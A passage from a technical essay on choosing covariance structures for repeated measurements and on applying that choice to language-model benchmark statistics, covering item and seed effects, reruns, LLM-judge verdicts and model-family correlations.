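An unstructured matrix can't have the wrong pattern, but every entry has to be estimated from the data. This is easy with three measurements. When the true structure in Ren and colleagues' simulation was compound symmetry, the unstructured model had a false-positive rate close to 5% and about the same power as the correct model. Estimation quickly gets harder as the number of measurements grows. In Haverkamp and Beauducel's 2017 simulation, the unstructured model had a false-positive rate of about 23% with 20 people and nine measurements, whether or not sphericity held, and the rate was still above 7.5% with 60 people.

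In *Differences of Type I error rates for ANOVA and Multilevel-Linear-Models*, Haverkamp and Beauducel (2019) then tested smaller samples and compared the statistics programs SAS and SPSS. The table shows the false-positive rates for an unstructured matrix with twelve measurements. The true structure was compound symmetry, so a model with two covariance parameters would have been correct.

| People | SAS | SAS with Kenward-Roger | SPSS |
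|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 56.3% | 36.9% | 69.4% |
| 30 | 19.6% | 9.9% | 24.7% |
| 100 | 7.8% | 5.7% | 8.8% |

With 15 people, the model estimates 78 variances and covariances from 180 scores. The standard errors are calculated as if these estimates were much more precise than they are. The Kenward-Roger adjustment is meant for this problem, but it removes only part of the error in small samples. Unlike the error from a wrong structure, this error shrinks as the number of people grows.

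SPSS and SAS gave different results on the same simulated data, although they supposedly used the same method. Haverkamp and Beauducel found no difference in the published algorithms, and changing how SAS calculated degrees of freedom did not reproduce the SPSS results. The results also differed for compound symmetry when sphericity was violated, with SPSS giving too many false positives and SAS too few. An analyst who relies on a published false-positive rate therefore needs to know which software produced it.

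Oberfeld and Franke (2012), in *Evaluating the robustness of repeated measures analyses*, are more optimistic about unstructured matrices. They simulated 3 to 100 people under 4, 8 or 16 conditions, with 5,000 datasets per setting. One true structure was compound symmetry, and the others had an ε of 0.5. With normally distributed data, an unstructured model with the Kenward-Roger adjustment needed more people than conditions, and it rejected the null hypothesis too often when there was only one more person than conditions. With larger samples, its false-positive rate was close to 5%. This is hard to reconcile with the 9.9% that Haverkamp and Beauducel found for 30 people and twelve measurements, also with SAS and Kenward-Roger. The two teams may have specified the model differently, but neither study establishes the reason for the discrepancy.

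Both studies found that the Huynh-Feldt correction largely controlled false positives. In Oberfeld and Franke's main simulations with normal data, it kept the false-positive rate below 7.5% in all but four of 204 settings. Those four had 16 conditions and fewer than seven people, and their rates were only slightly higher. Haverkamp and Beauducel found rates near 5% with the correction in both programs. The F-test can use such small samples because it needs only an overall variance and an estimate of ε, rather than a separate estimate of every covariance.

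An unstructured model can also fail to produce an answer, because software fits mixed models by searching for the best parameter values and the search may not converge. Oberfeld and Franke had few such failures once there were more people than conditions. When a fit fails, analysts may switch to a simpler structure, which brings back the risk of choosing a wrong one.

All these results are for normally distributed scores. Oberfeld and Franke repeated their simulations with two strongly skewed distributions, and no method controlled the false-positive rate across a wide range of settings. Some rates were too high and others too low, even with 100 people. Choosing the correct covariance structure did not solve the problem. Oberfeld and Franke suggest averaging many trials for each person and condition, because averages are closer to normal than single scores. For their most skewed distribution,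 averaging 30 trials lowers the skewness, a measure of asymmetry, from 6.2 to 1.1.

### Invented laws and correlation over time

In simulations the researcher chooses the true covariance structure, but two studies used real data in which any effect found had to be a false positive. *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan, 2004) tested a method that economists use to estimate the effects of a law by comparing the change in states that adopted it with the change in states that did not.

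Bertrand and colleagues took the wages of about 540,000 women in the 50 US states from 1979 to 1999 and tested the effects of made-up laws. For each law, they picked 25 states and a starting year at random, then tested whether the law had affected wages. A regression on the individual women found a significant effect for 67.5% of the laws, partly because women in the same state and year share a local economy. After they allowed for correlation within each state and year, the rate was still 44%.

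The remaining error came from assuming that a state's wage level in one year is independent of its level in the next. After removing stable differences between states and national changes from year to year, Bertrand and colleagues found correlations of 0.51 between neighbouring years, 0.44 between years two apart and 0.33 between years three apart. A law that stays in force can easily coincide with a long run of unusually high or low wages. When they switched the invented laws on and off in random years, the false-positive rate fell to 5%. The wage correlations were the same, but the comparison no longer depended on slow changes in wages.

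Bertrand and colleagues found that an AR(1) correction reduced the false-positive rate only from 49% to 24%. AR(1) seems a natural choice for data like these, and four of the five published studies that had tried to correct the problem used an autoregressive model. But with a correlation of 0.51 between neighbouring years, AR(1) implies 0.26 at two years and 0.13 at three, far below the actual figures. Short series also make the estimate of ρ, the correlation between neighbouring years, too low. In artificial data that followed AR(1) with ρ = 0.8, the estimate was 0.62 and the test rejected 20.5% of the time. Supplying the true value reduced this to 6%. Supplying 0.8 for the real wage data left the rate at 18%, because the correlations in those data did not follow the AR(1) pattern.

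The number of states made little difference to the uncorrected method's false-positive rate, which was 49% with 50 states and 38% with six. The number of years mattered much more. With 50 states, the rate was 15% for seven years and 8% for five. A block bootstrap, which keeps each state's years together by resampling whole states, had a rate of 6.5% with 50 states. It needs no formula for how the correlation weakens over time, but it needs enough states to resample.

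### Resting brains and correlation over space

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records brain activity in thousands of small cubes called voxels. Noise in neighbouring voxels is correlated, so a group of adjacent voxels can appear active by chance. Cluster inference treats such a group as a finding only if it is larger than a threshold size that chance would not usually produce. To set that threshold, an analyst has to know how the correlation declines with distance. If the correlation extends further than in the analyst's model, large clusters will arise by chance more often than expected.

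In the preprint *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested three widely used software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, on scans of 396 healthy people at rest. They analysed random groups as if the people had been doing a task, and counted every significant result as a false positive. They ran 1,920,000 group analyses, 1,000 for each combination of settings, and measured the familywise error rate, which is the share of analyses with at least one false positive anywhere in the brain.

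For cluster inference, the familywise error rate was far above the nominal 5%, reaching as high as 70% in the published version, *Cluster failure* (2016). The paper attributes this mainly to the packages' assumption that correlation declines with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, which the real noise did not follow. Tests of individual voxels on the same scans were valid, with error rates often below 5%.

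Some headlines misread the 70% figure as the share of reported findings that are false. It is the chance of at least one false positive in an analysis, as Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) explains. The wrong correlation shape was also not the only cause of the high false-positive rates. Eklund and colleagues attributed the AFNI package's particularly high rates partly to a 15-year-old bug, according to *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017), a letter from AFNI's maintainers.

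*Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* makes the more technical objection that cluster inference failed only when the threshold for counting a voxel towards a cluster was low. It adds that specialists already knew the underlying approximation breaks down at low thresholds. The objection limits the range of affected studies, but the approximation still failed for those that used a low threshold.

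Eklund and colleagues also ran a permutation test on the same scans. To compare two groups, the test shuffles the group labels many times and records the largest cluster each time, so every shuffle retains the real spatial correlation. Its familywise error rate was close to 5% for both clusters and individual voxels.

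## How benchmark correlations differ from those in time and space

In the wage data and the brain scans, correlation faded with distance. Most benchmark scores are correlated because they share an item, a training seed, a prompt or a judge. Two scores either share such a factor or they don't, so there is no distance over which the correlation could fade.

### Scores in a table of items and seeds

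Suppose a developer trains several models with one recipe and different training seeds, then scores each model once on every item. The scores fill a table with one row per item and one column per seed. This is a crossed design, because every item meets every seed. The score of item i under seed j is a sum of five parts:

score = μ + b_i + s_j + d_ij + w_ij

Here μ is the recipe's overall mean. The item's shift b_i has variance σ_b² and is positive for easy items. The seed's shift s_j has variance σ_s² and applies to every item that this model answers. The interaction d_ij, with variance σ_d², is the amount by which model j does better or worse on item i than the two shifts predict. Decoding noise w_ij has variance σ_w². If all these parts are independent random effects, the covariance of two scores is the variance of the parts they have in common. For two items and two seeds it is

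```
                  item 1   item 1   item 2   item 2
                  seed 1   seed 2   seed 1   seed 2
item 1, seed 1    T        σ_b²     σ_s²     0
item 1, seed 2    σ_b²     T        0        σ_s²
item 2, seed 1    σ_s²     0        T        σ_b²
item 2, seed 2    0        σ_s²     σ_b²     T
```

with T = σ_b² + σ_s² + σ_d² + σ_w². The interaction and the noise appear only on the diagonal, because each belongs to a single score.

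In this matrix, two scores that share neither item nor seed have a covariance of exactly zero. The matrix therefore can't be AR(1), however the scores are ordered, because AR(1) correlations shrink with each step but never reach zero. It doesn't have compound symmetry either, because that would require the same covariance for every pair.

Wang points out that a training seed can shift scores on many items together, but a decoding seed does not, because the model draws fresh randomness for each item. With decoding seeds, the variance of the seed's shift, σ_s², is therefore zero, and the matrix splits into one block per item, each with compound symmetry. The design effect 1 + (m − 1) × ICC is correct in that case, but wrong for training seeds and for prompts and judges that shift many items at once.

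With N items and S seeds, the variance of the overall mean is

σ_b²/N + σ_s²/S + (σ_d² + σ_w²)/(NS)

Suppose 500 items are each scored with 5 seeds, and scores correlate at 0.5 if they share an item and at 0.01 if they share a seed. In units of the variance of one score, the variance of the mean then has an item term of 0.0010, a seed term of 0.0020 and a residual term of 0.0002. The seed correlation is one-fiftieth of the item correlation but contributes twice as much variance, because each seed affects 500 scores and each item only five. Grouping the scores by item and ignoring the seeds gives a variance of 0.0012 instead of 0.0032. A test of whether the recipe's mean equals some target would then have a false-positive rate of 23% instead of the nominal 5%. Adding items would not help, because only more seeds would shrink the seed term.

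Psychologists face the same design when many participants respond to the same words or pictures. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (Frossard and Renaud, 2020) compares several sets of random effects for such data and finds that both very simple and very complex ones give unreliable results. For an experiment with three factors of three levels each, the structures range from two variance parameters to 90, and software often fails to fit the most complex one. One team retracted a study linking hormone levels to make-up preferences solely because its model was too simple, giving people and pictures their own general levels but not their own responses to the conditions.

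Frossard and Renaud also say that an analyst can include a random effect for a unit's own response to a condition only if the experiment measured that unit under several conditions. In a comparison of two recipes, every item is tested under both, so the analyst can include a random effect for how the difference between recipes varies across items. The same applies to prompts and judges used for both recipes, but not to training seeds, because each seed belongs to only one recipe.

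### Items have no natural order

Years have a natural order, but the order of questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary. An analyst who applies AR(1) to the questions treats file order as if it were time.

The numbers that follow are a worked example, not results from a study. A benchmark consists of many groups of fifty items, and any two scores in a group have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The analyst assumes AR(1) with the same correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring items. The implied design effect is

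1 + 2 × [(49/50) × 0.2 + (48/50) × 0.2² + (47/50) × 0.2³ + …] = 1.49

The true variance of the mean is 10.8/1.49 = 7.3 times the assumed one.

| Structure the analyst assumes | Implied design effect | False-positive rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1 | 55% |
| AR(1), 0.2 between neighbours | 1.49 | 47% |
| Compound symmetry, 0.2 for every pair | 10.8 | 5% |

AR(1) is barely better than ignoring the correlation. Each item has a correlation of 0.2 with 49 others, and these correlations add up to 9.8. Under AR(1), the correlation is 0.2 with the two adjacent items, 0.04 with the next two, 0.008 with the two after that and so on, which adds up to no more than 0.5.

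Estimating the AR(1) correlation from the data would not fix this. The likelihood of an AR(1) model with normal errors depends on the data only through the squared scores and the products of neighbouring scores, so with enough data the estimate approaches 0.2, however strongly distant items are correlated. The result also depends on the order of the questions, so sorting them alphabetically can change the estimated correlation and the p-value even though every score is the same. Compound symmetry within known groups gives the same result in any order.

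### The variance of a 0/1 score depends on accuracy

Statistical models for normally distributed scores have separate parameters for the mean and the variance, but the mean of a score that can only be 0 or 1 determines its variance. If the probability of a correct answer is p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. An item that an AI model always passes or always fails has no decoding noise.

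This does little harm when comparing two models, because under the null hypothesis they have the same accuracy and so the same variance. It matters when one analysis covers a whole leaderboard. By Wang's rule of thumb, the variance of the paired difference is about 0.25 for two models near 50% accuracy and 0.09 for two models near 90%. If an analyst used the average, 0.17, for every pair, the false-positive rate would be about 11% for the weaker pair and 0.7% for the stronger one.

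Accuracy also limits correlation. If one model scores 90% and another 50%, the two agree most when the stronger model passes everything the weaker one passes. Even then, the correlation of their scores is only

(0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5) / √(0.09 × 0.25) = 0.33

Two models that both score 50% can have any correlation up to 1, but the maximum is lower when two models' scores differ. On a leaderboard with a wide range of scores, it is therefore impossible for every pair of models to have the same high correlation.

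Logistic models avoid predicting accuracies below 0% or above 100% by adding the random effects to the log-odds of a correct answer. A shift of one unit on that scale raises accuracy from 50% to 73%, but from 99% only to 99.6%. Variance shares on the log-odds scale are not ICCs, so they can't be used in the design-effect formula. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated groups of 8 to 16 questions in which 30% of the log-odds variance lay between groups. If that 30% were an ICC, the formula would give a standard error 2.1 times the naive one for groups of twelve questions. The average ratio in the simulation was about 1.4, because the ICC of the 0/1 scores was smaller than 0.30.

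### Related models fail on the same items

A mixed model can compare several language models at once by giving each question a random effect that all the language models share. Mandujano Reyes fitted one to six small language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 14 subjects. The first version had a random effect for the subject but none for the question. Its standard error for a difference between two language models was 0.0157, about what it would be if they had answered separate questions. Adding a random effect for the question lowered it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 of a paired test. Most of this gain came from accounting for the difficulty of individual questions, because every language model had answered the same questions in every subject and the subject effects cancelled out of the comparison.

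A shared question effect gives every pair of models the same covariance. This is compound symmetry again, with items in place of people and models in place of repeated measurements. But real pairs of models differ greatly in how much they have in common. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A fine-tuned version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini got 3,253 items right and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 3,239, but exactly one of the two was correct on 2,158 items (37%).

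The per-item variance of the difference between Phi's and DeepSeek's scores is therefore about 0.37, and their correlation is 0.24. For Kübler and colleagues' model and its compressed copy, the variance is 0.10 and the correlation is 0.8. The two comparisons need different error bars, because a one-point gap on 5,761 items would be 2.4 standard errors for the model and its compressed copy but only 1.2 for Phi and DeepSeek.

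These differences arise partly because an item can be easier for one family of models than for others. A model's score on item i can be written as the model's mean plus three shifts: one shared by all models, with variance σ_b², one shared by its family, with variance σ_g², and one of its own, with variance σ_h², which includes decoding noise. For two models from the same family, the first two shifts cancel, so the difference in their scores has variance 2σ_h². For models from different families, the family shifts remain and the variance is 2σ_h² + 2σ_g².

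Suppose a benchmark compares four models, two from each of two families, with a correlation of 0.8 within a family and 0.5 across families. If each score has a variance of 1, the difference between two models' scores has a variance of 0.4 within a family and 1.0 across families. A statistical model with compound symmetry assigns all six pairs the average variance, 0.8. Its false-positive rate is 8% for pairs across families and 0.6% for pairs within a family. Box's ε is 0.67, in the range where Blanca and colleagues found too many false positives with the uncorrected F-test. A separate paired test for each pair avoids the problem because it estimates the variance of that pair's own differences.

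Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for item-by-family effects in five benchmarks. They sorted models by name into families such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and split the accounts that had published the models into two halves. In each half they estimated how much each item favoured each family, after adjusting for the item's difficulty and several dimensions of model ability. The median correlation between the two halves' estimates was 0.31 to 0.59, depending on the benchmark. The effects are therefore more than noise, since the two halves had no publishers in common.

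They then kept the half of the items with the weakest family effects and rescored models from publishers whose results they had not used to pick those items. In four benchmarks, 31% to 47% of close pairs (models originally scoring within one point of each other) from different families changed order, compared with 11% to 25% under random selections with the same mix of subjects and difficulty. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, both kinds of selection reversed about a third of the pairs, although its item-by-family effects also replicated. Close pairs within one family also changed order more often than under random selection, so family effects explain only part of the result. A different adjustment for ability reduced the excess over random selection in the four benchmarks from 17–29 percentage points to 8–23.

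Zheng and Yang could not tell from an item's content which model family it would favour. Two language models labelled strongly affected items and matched controls on ten yes-or-no traits, and no trait reliably separated the two groups. Grouping items by broad topic is therefore unlikely to capture these effects, and averaging them out requires more items rather than more runs.

Family names are also an imperfect guide to shared failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on the HELM leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured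 the distance between models by how well a program could compress their answers to open-ended questions together. Models that were further apart shared fewer wrong answers on ten benchmarks, but the association was modest (average partial correlation −0.22).

Neither measure gives the covariance of 0/1 scores directly. That covariance depends on how often both models are wrong, even if they choose different wrong answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of that correlation arises because, on each question, every model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome.

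### Where order and distance do matter

Some evaluations do produce scores with a meaningful order. Successive checkpoints, the snapshots saved during training, differ by a limited number of training steps, so their scores are probably correlated. Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Averaging each task's score over five consecutive checkpoints raised the ratio of the gap between the runs to its standard error from 1.7 to 3.5.

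In these data, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from variation in the models' answers. If that variation had been independent from one checkpoint to the next, the ratio would have risen to about 3.6. Little of the noise on individual tasks therefore seems to have persisted between checkpoints. This evidence is indirect and comes from only one comparison, and the gap also changed with the averaging. A slow drift that moved all tasks together would not show up in a standard error based on variation between tasks.

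Questions asked in one conversation also have an order. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, explains that a model generates each reply from text that includes its earlier replies. This makes the model more consistent at first, but as the conversation grows, recent turns can outweigh earlier ones and the model may contradict itself. The correlation between two answers could plausibly weaken with the number of turns between them, so AR(1) is at least a reasonable candidate. It can also handle right-or-wrong scores. *Modeling Issues with Eye Tracking Data* (2025) describes its use for binary measurements taken in sequence.

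A conversation can also change the expected score, and no covariance structure corrects for this. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compared answers given with the full conversation history to answers to the same questions in a fresh context. In the selected cases, the history multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.055. That would reduce an accuracy of 90% to 33%. Starting a new conversation for each item removes the problem, unless the benchmark is meant to measure the conversation itself.

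Models behind an online service can also change over time. Lin notes that providers sometimes update a model unannounced, so the same prompt may get different answers in March and September. All items scored on the same day share the effect of that day's version. If a tester runs model A in March and model B in September, an update looks like a difference between the models, and no covariance structure can separate the two. Alternating between A and B over the same period spreads most of the drift across both. Switching the invented laws on and off at random similarly protected Bertrand and colleagues' test from slow changes in wages.

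Items may also be close in meaning. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) summarises research that found a relationship between how similarly two questions are worded and how strongly people's answers to them correlate. The evidence for benchmarks is weaker. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) used text embeddings to test whether items with similar text had similar patterns of success across 8 to 14 models. They found a clear relationship in only one of four benchmarks, a news summarisation task.

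On ANLI, which asks whether a statement follows from a passage, items with similar passages and statements did not tend to have similar results. ANLI also includes people's explanations of why a model got an item wrong, and items with similar explanations did have similar results. The correlations seem to depend on the kind of reasoning an item requires, which its wording may not reveal.

Luo and colleagues estimated distances between items from models' results instead of the items' text. Their method places models and items on a map where, after accounting for the model's overall performance and the items' difficulty, a model is more likely to pass items near it. Items from the same task were often separated on the map by their correct answer. In Web of Lies, a set of yes-or-no logic puzzles, one model passed all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and failed all 128 whose answer was "No".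 Another model did the reverse. The differences between these two models' scores are perfectly correlated across items with the same answer, regardless of the items' order or topic.

Such distances depend on the models and on the scoring. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues kept the prompt the same and found stronger grouping by correct answer when they scored the option's letter than when they scored its text. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), which measures similarity between items from a model's predictions, found fairly consistent patterns within model families on many benchmarks. Item distances measured on one family may therefore not suit another.

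Statistical methods for distance-based correlation already exist. *Generalized Correlation Regression for Disentangling Dependence in Clustered Data* (2025) lets the correlation between two observations depend on how much they differ in measured characteristics, which could include the meaning of a text. A literature search found no study that uses text similarity to calculate the standard error of a benchmark score, though one may exist.

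A few analyses of language-model scores use compound symmetry, including Mandujano Reyes's mixed model and a regression in *Knowledge After Collapse* that assumes equal correlation among answers to the same question. A search found no AR(1) or unstructured matrices fitted to benchmark scores. An unstructured matrix is impractical for items, since HumanEval's 164 problems alone would require 13,530 variances and covariances. It is practical for models measured on shared items, where it gives each pair of models its own covariance. Six models need only 21 entries, which 1,497 questions can estimate well.

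## Repeated runs of the same item

The simplest repeated design runs one model m times on each of N items, with a new decoding seed each time. An analyst who pools the N × m scores tests them as if they came from N × m different items.

Treating repeated runs as independent observations fails for claims about new items, because a rerun only draws another answer to the same item. Scoring 100 items five times produces 500 answers but only 100 draws from the population of items.

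### Reruns that change nothing

Kübler and colleagues consider the extreme case in which every rerun gives the same result. Suppose a model and its compressed copy disagree on 20 of 100 items, with only the original right on 12 and only the copy right on the other 8. McNemar's test checks whether the disagreements split more unevenly than coin tosses would. For 12 against 8, the one-sided p-value is 0.25, so there is little evidence that compression did harm.

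Now the analyst reruns both models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word and should repeat itself exactly. Each rerun reproduces the 12 and the 8, so it adds no new information. But the pooled counts are 60 against 40 after five runs (p = 0.028) and 120 against 80 after ten (p = 0.003). With enough reruns, any uneven split produces an arbitrarily small p-value.

If all runs of an item give the same score, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 and the design effect equals m, the number of runs per item. A nominal two-sided 5% test that treats the runs as independent would then reject a true null hypothesis about 38% of the time with five runs per item and 66% with twenty.

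Real evaluations can come close to the limit. Kübler and colleagues ran the same evaluation command twice for Llama 3.1 8B. No scores changed on four of the six benchmarks, which have 19,741 items in total. On a fifth, a set of 5,000 hard mathematics problems, 6.6% of scores changed, because small rounding errors can alter the generated text. The share of scores that change between two runs is on average 2σ_w², so σ_w² was about 0.033 on this benchmark. Accuracy was 45%, so the ICC was about 0.87.

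Repeated runs are most common on benchmarks with few items. In autumn 2025, Artificial Analysis ran the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics contest ten times each for its Intelligence Index, a public ranking of language models, but the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro only once. Ten runs reduce decoding noise, but the resulting 300 scores still come from 30 problems. Kübler and colleagues therefore average the runs of each item before any significance test.

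### Five runs on 99 programming problems

Reruns vary at higher temperatures, and the LeetCode data from Zhou and colleagues can be used to measure how much. The data cover 16 models from five providers at a temperature of 0.3. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of two prompts, one with detailed instructions and one with minimal ones. LeetCode's checker graded each of the 15,840 programs as correct or incorrect.

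On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. The intraclass correlation was therefore high. With the detailed prompt, it ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo. The median was 0.744 with the detailed prompt and 0.774 with the minimal prompt, excluding from both medians two models that ran under different settings.

The median ICC gives a design effect of about 4, so the pooled interval is about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. Zhou and colleagues don't report the resulting false-positive rate, but it can be calculated from the design effect. If a nominal 5% test pooled the runs to check whether one model's expected pass rate on new problems equals a target such as 60%, it would reject a true null hypothesis about 33% of the time. The lowest and highest ICCs give 29% and 37%.

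This calculation assumes that every pair of runs of an item is equally correlated. Zhou and colleagues checked this assumption. Pass rates for runs numbered 1 to 5 differed by at most 0.8 points with the detailed prompt and 1.4 with the minimal one. On problems with mixed results, runs with neighbouring numbers agreed 49.7% of the time and other pairs 51.9%. Under an AR(1) structure, neighbours would agree more often, so these data give no reason to use one. The check is weak because the run numbers only label requests sent in one batch, and the order in which the provider processed them is unknown. It would also miss a provider returning one stored answer for all five runs, which would push the ICC towards 1.

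### Which neighbours on the leaderboard differ

Zhou and colleagues ranked the 16 models by pass rate and compared each with the next. They resampled the problems, using the same resample for every model, and then resampled the runs within each problem. At the 95% level, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs were unresolved. The three resolved pairs had gaps of 6.9 to 8.3 points, and the largest unresolved gap was 5.5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate, 86.7%, but ranked first in only 57% of resamples. Zhou and colleagues did not correct the 15 comparisons for multiple testing, and a correction would have left even more pairs unresolved.

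Zhou and colleagues warn that pooled intervals would make models look different when the data can't distinguish them. Their published pass rates don't support this for neighbouring models. An ordinary two-sample test that treats each model's 495 runs as independent would have found only the same three pairs significant. Its standard errors for those pairs are 2.7 to 3.2 points, while the resampling results imply roughly 3.3 to 3.6. Pooling the runs understates the standard error, but ignoring that both models were tested on the same problems overstates it, and the two errors nearly cancel here. The other 12 pairs are unresolved mainly because 99 problems are too few to detect small gaps.

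### How much precision reruns can buy

Reruns remove only decoding noise, so the variance of a model's mean score falls from (σ_b² + σ_w²)/N with one run to σ_b²/N with infinitely many. The ratio of the two is

(σ_b² + σ_w²) / σ_b² = 1 / ICC

For a claim about new items, repeated runs can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1/ICC. Zhou and colleagues found a median of 1.34 for this limit, with a range of 1.05 to 1.71. An interval's width varies with the square root of the variance, so unlimited reruns would narrow it by 1 − √ICC, which is 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the most decoding noise. Five runs would narrow it by about 11% for the median model. Adding 34 problems to the existing 99 would narrow that model's interval as much as unlimited reruns.

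Reruns can still be worth buying if new problems are expensive. Let a new problem cost c_p and one generated answer c_g. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when the number of runs per problem is

m* = √[(σ_w² / σ_b²) × (c_p / c_g)]

With the typical variance ratio in these data, 0.28, a second run becomes worth considering when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer. Five runs are optimal when it costs about 88 times as much. A hand-written problem with a tested solution could easily cost more than that, while a problem from a large existing collection costs almost nothing. The exact number of runs matters little. If a problem cost about 880 times as much as an answer, 16 runs would be optimal, but using five would make the interval only 1.3% wider than it needs to be.

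### Ten verdicts from one judge

Language models also grade answers, and testers sometimes combine several verdicts from the same judge on the same answer. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) measured how much the extra verdicts add. Seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judged whether responses to reasoning questions agreed with the correct answers. Each model judged 250 human-labeled responses, giving ten verdicts per response with each of three prompts at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 52,500 verdicts.

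A good judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, which by itself makes repeated verdicts on one response agree. Zhang and Martinez removed this effect by calculating the ICC separately for right and wrong responses. On the main dataset, VerifyBench, the ICC was still between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts on one response gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts.

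Collecting more verdicts per response would hardly help, because the effective number of verdicts from m runs, m/[1 + (m − 1) × ICC], can never exceed 1/ICC. For the most repetitive judge with the standard prompt, going from ten verdicts to twenty would raise the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123. Larger models were not consistently less repetitive. With the same prompt, the smallest judge had the highest design effect, but a judge with 26 billion parameters had the second highest.

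At the median design effect across both datasets and all prompts, the standard error was about 2.7 times what the independence formula gives. A nominal 5% test of a judge's acceptance rate that used the independence formula would therefore have a false-positive rate of about 47%.

The correlation can bias estimates as well as standard errors. One common model estimates a judge's error rates without human labels, from how its verdicts on each response split. It assumes that verdicts are independent once the true label is fixed. Under that assumption, a unanimous vote is almost certainly right, because ten independent errors would rarely coincide. But a judge that repeats its mistakes can be unanimous and wrong. Zhang and Martinez fitted the model in 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, and it underestimated the sum of the two error rates every time, by a median of 0.31. The model's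 nominal 95% interval for the rate of accepting wrong answers never contained the rate calculated from the human labels.

Adding one parameter for the ICC raised the coverage of that interval to 90% on VerifyBench but made it about twelve times as wide. Coverage was still poor when verdicts were nearly duplicates. In simulations with ten verdicts per response, the model's interval for the summed error rates contained the true value 95% of the time at an ICC of 0.25 but only 56% of the time at 0.75, even though the simulated data followed exactly the structure the model assumed.

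### Comparing two models

The 33% applies to a test of one model's score. If an analyst instead pools the N × m run-by-run differences between two models, the design effect depends on how strongly the differences from one item are correlated:

ICC of differences = V_gap / (V_gap + V_noise)

where V_gap is the variance across items of the difference in pass probability, and V_noise is the sum of the two models' decoding variances. In the table of four items and three runs, model A's scores have an ICC of 0.70 and model B's 0.73, but the ICC of their differences is only 0.22.

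Wang measured both parts for many pairs of models, calling the first data noise and the second prediction noise. Prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per model and problem, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. If the ratio is one half, the variance ratio is one quarter, so the ICC of differences is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. With five runs, the design effect is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the pooled test has a false-positive rate of about 14%.

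The table extends the calculation to other ratios.

| Data standard error ÷ prediction standard error | ICC of differences | False-positive rate, 5 pooled runs | False-positive rate, 20 pooled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.03 | 6% | 11% |
| 1/2 | 0.20 | 14% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 26% | 55% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 34% | 63% |

The first row matches the two training runs that Wang compared on SWE-bench Verified. Pooling five runs would have barely raised the false-positive rate in that comparison. With twenty runs, even an ICC of 0.03 doubles the rate.

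A low ICC also makes reruns more useful. At an ICC of 0.2, unlimited reruns would narrow the interval for the gap between two models by 1 − √0.2, or 55%, compared with 14% for one model's score in the LeetCode data. On HumanEval, Wang estimates that averaging away the decoding noise lowers the gap needed for significance in a paired test from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. The gain comes from averaging each item's runs, and the correct standard error is then based on the spread of those averages.

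### When the gap itself varies between items

An ICC of 0.2 is not a safe default for comparing models. For the three resolved pairs in the LeetCode ranking, the resampling results and each model's variances together imply that the paired differences have an ICC of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. This estimate is rough and based on only three pairs, but it suggests that pooling five paired differences per problem would give a false-positive rate between 23% and 31%. Zhou and colleagues left three gaps of 4.6 to 5.5 points unresolved, and such a test would probably have declared those significant too. Leaving the runs unpaired had offset the error from pooling, and pairing them removes that offset.

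A code-review experiment produced even higher values. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, asked seven models to correct 36 flawed programs, giving them the requested changes both as a plain list and as comments on the relevant lines of code. With 13 runs per program and format, each model had 468 pairs of runs. The experiment compares two formats for one model rather than two models, but the differences have the same structure.

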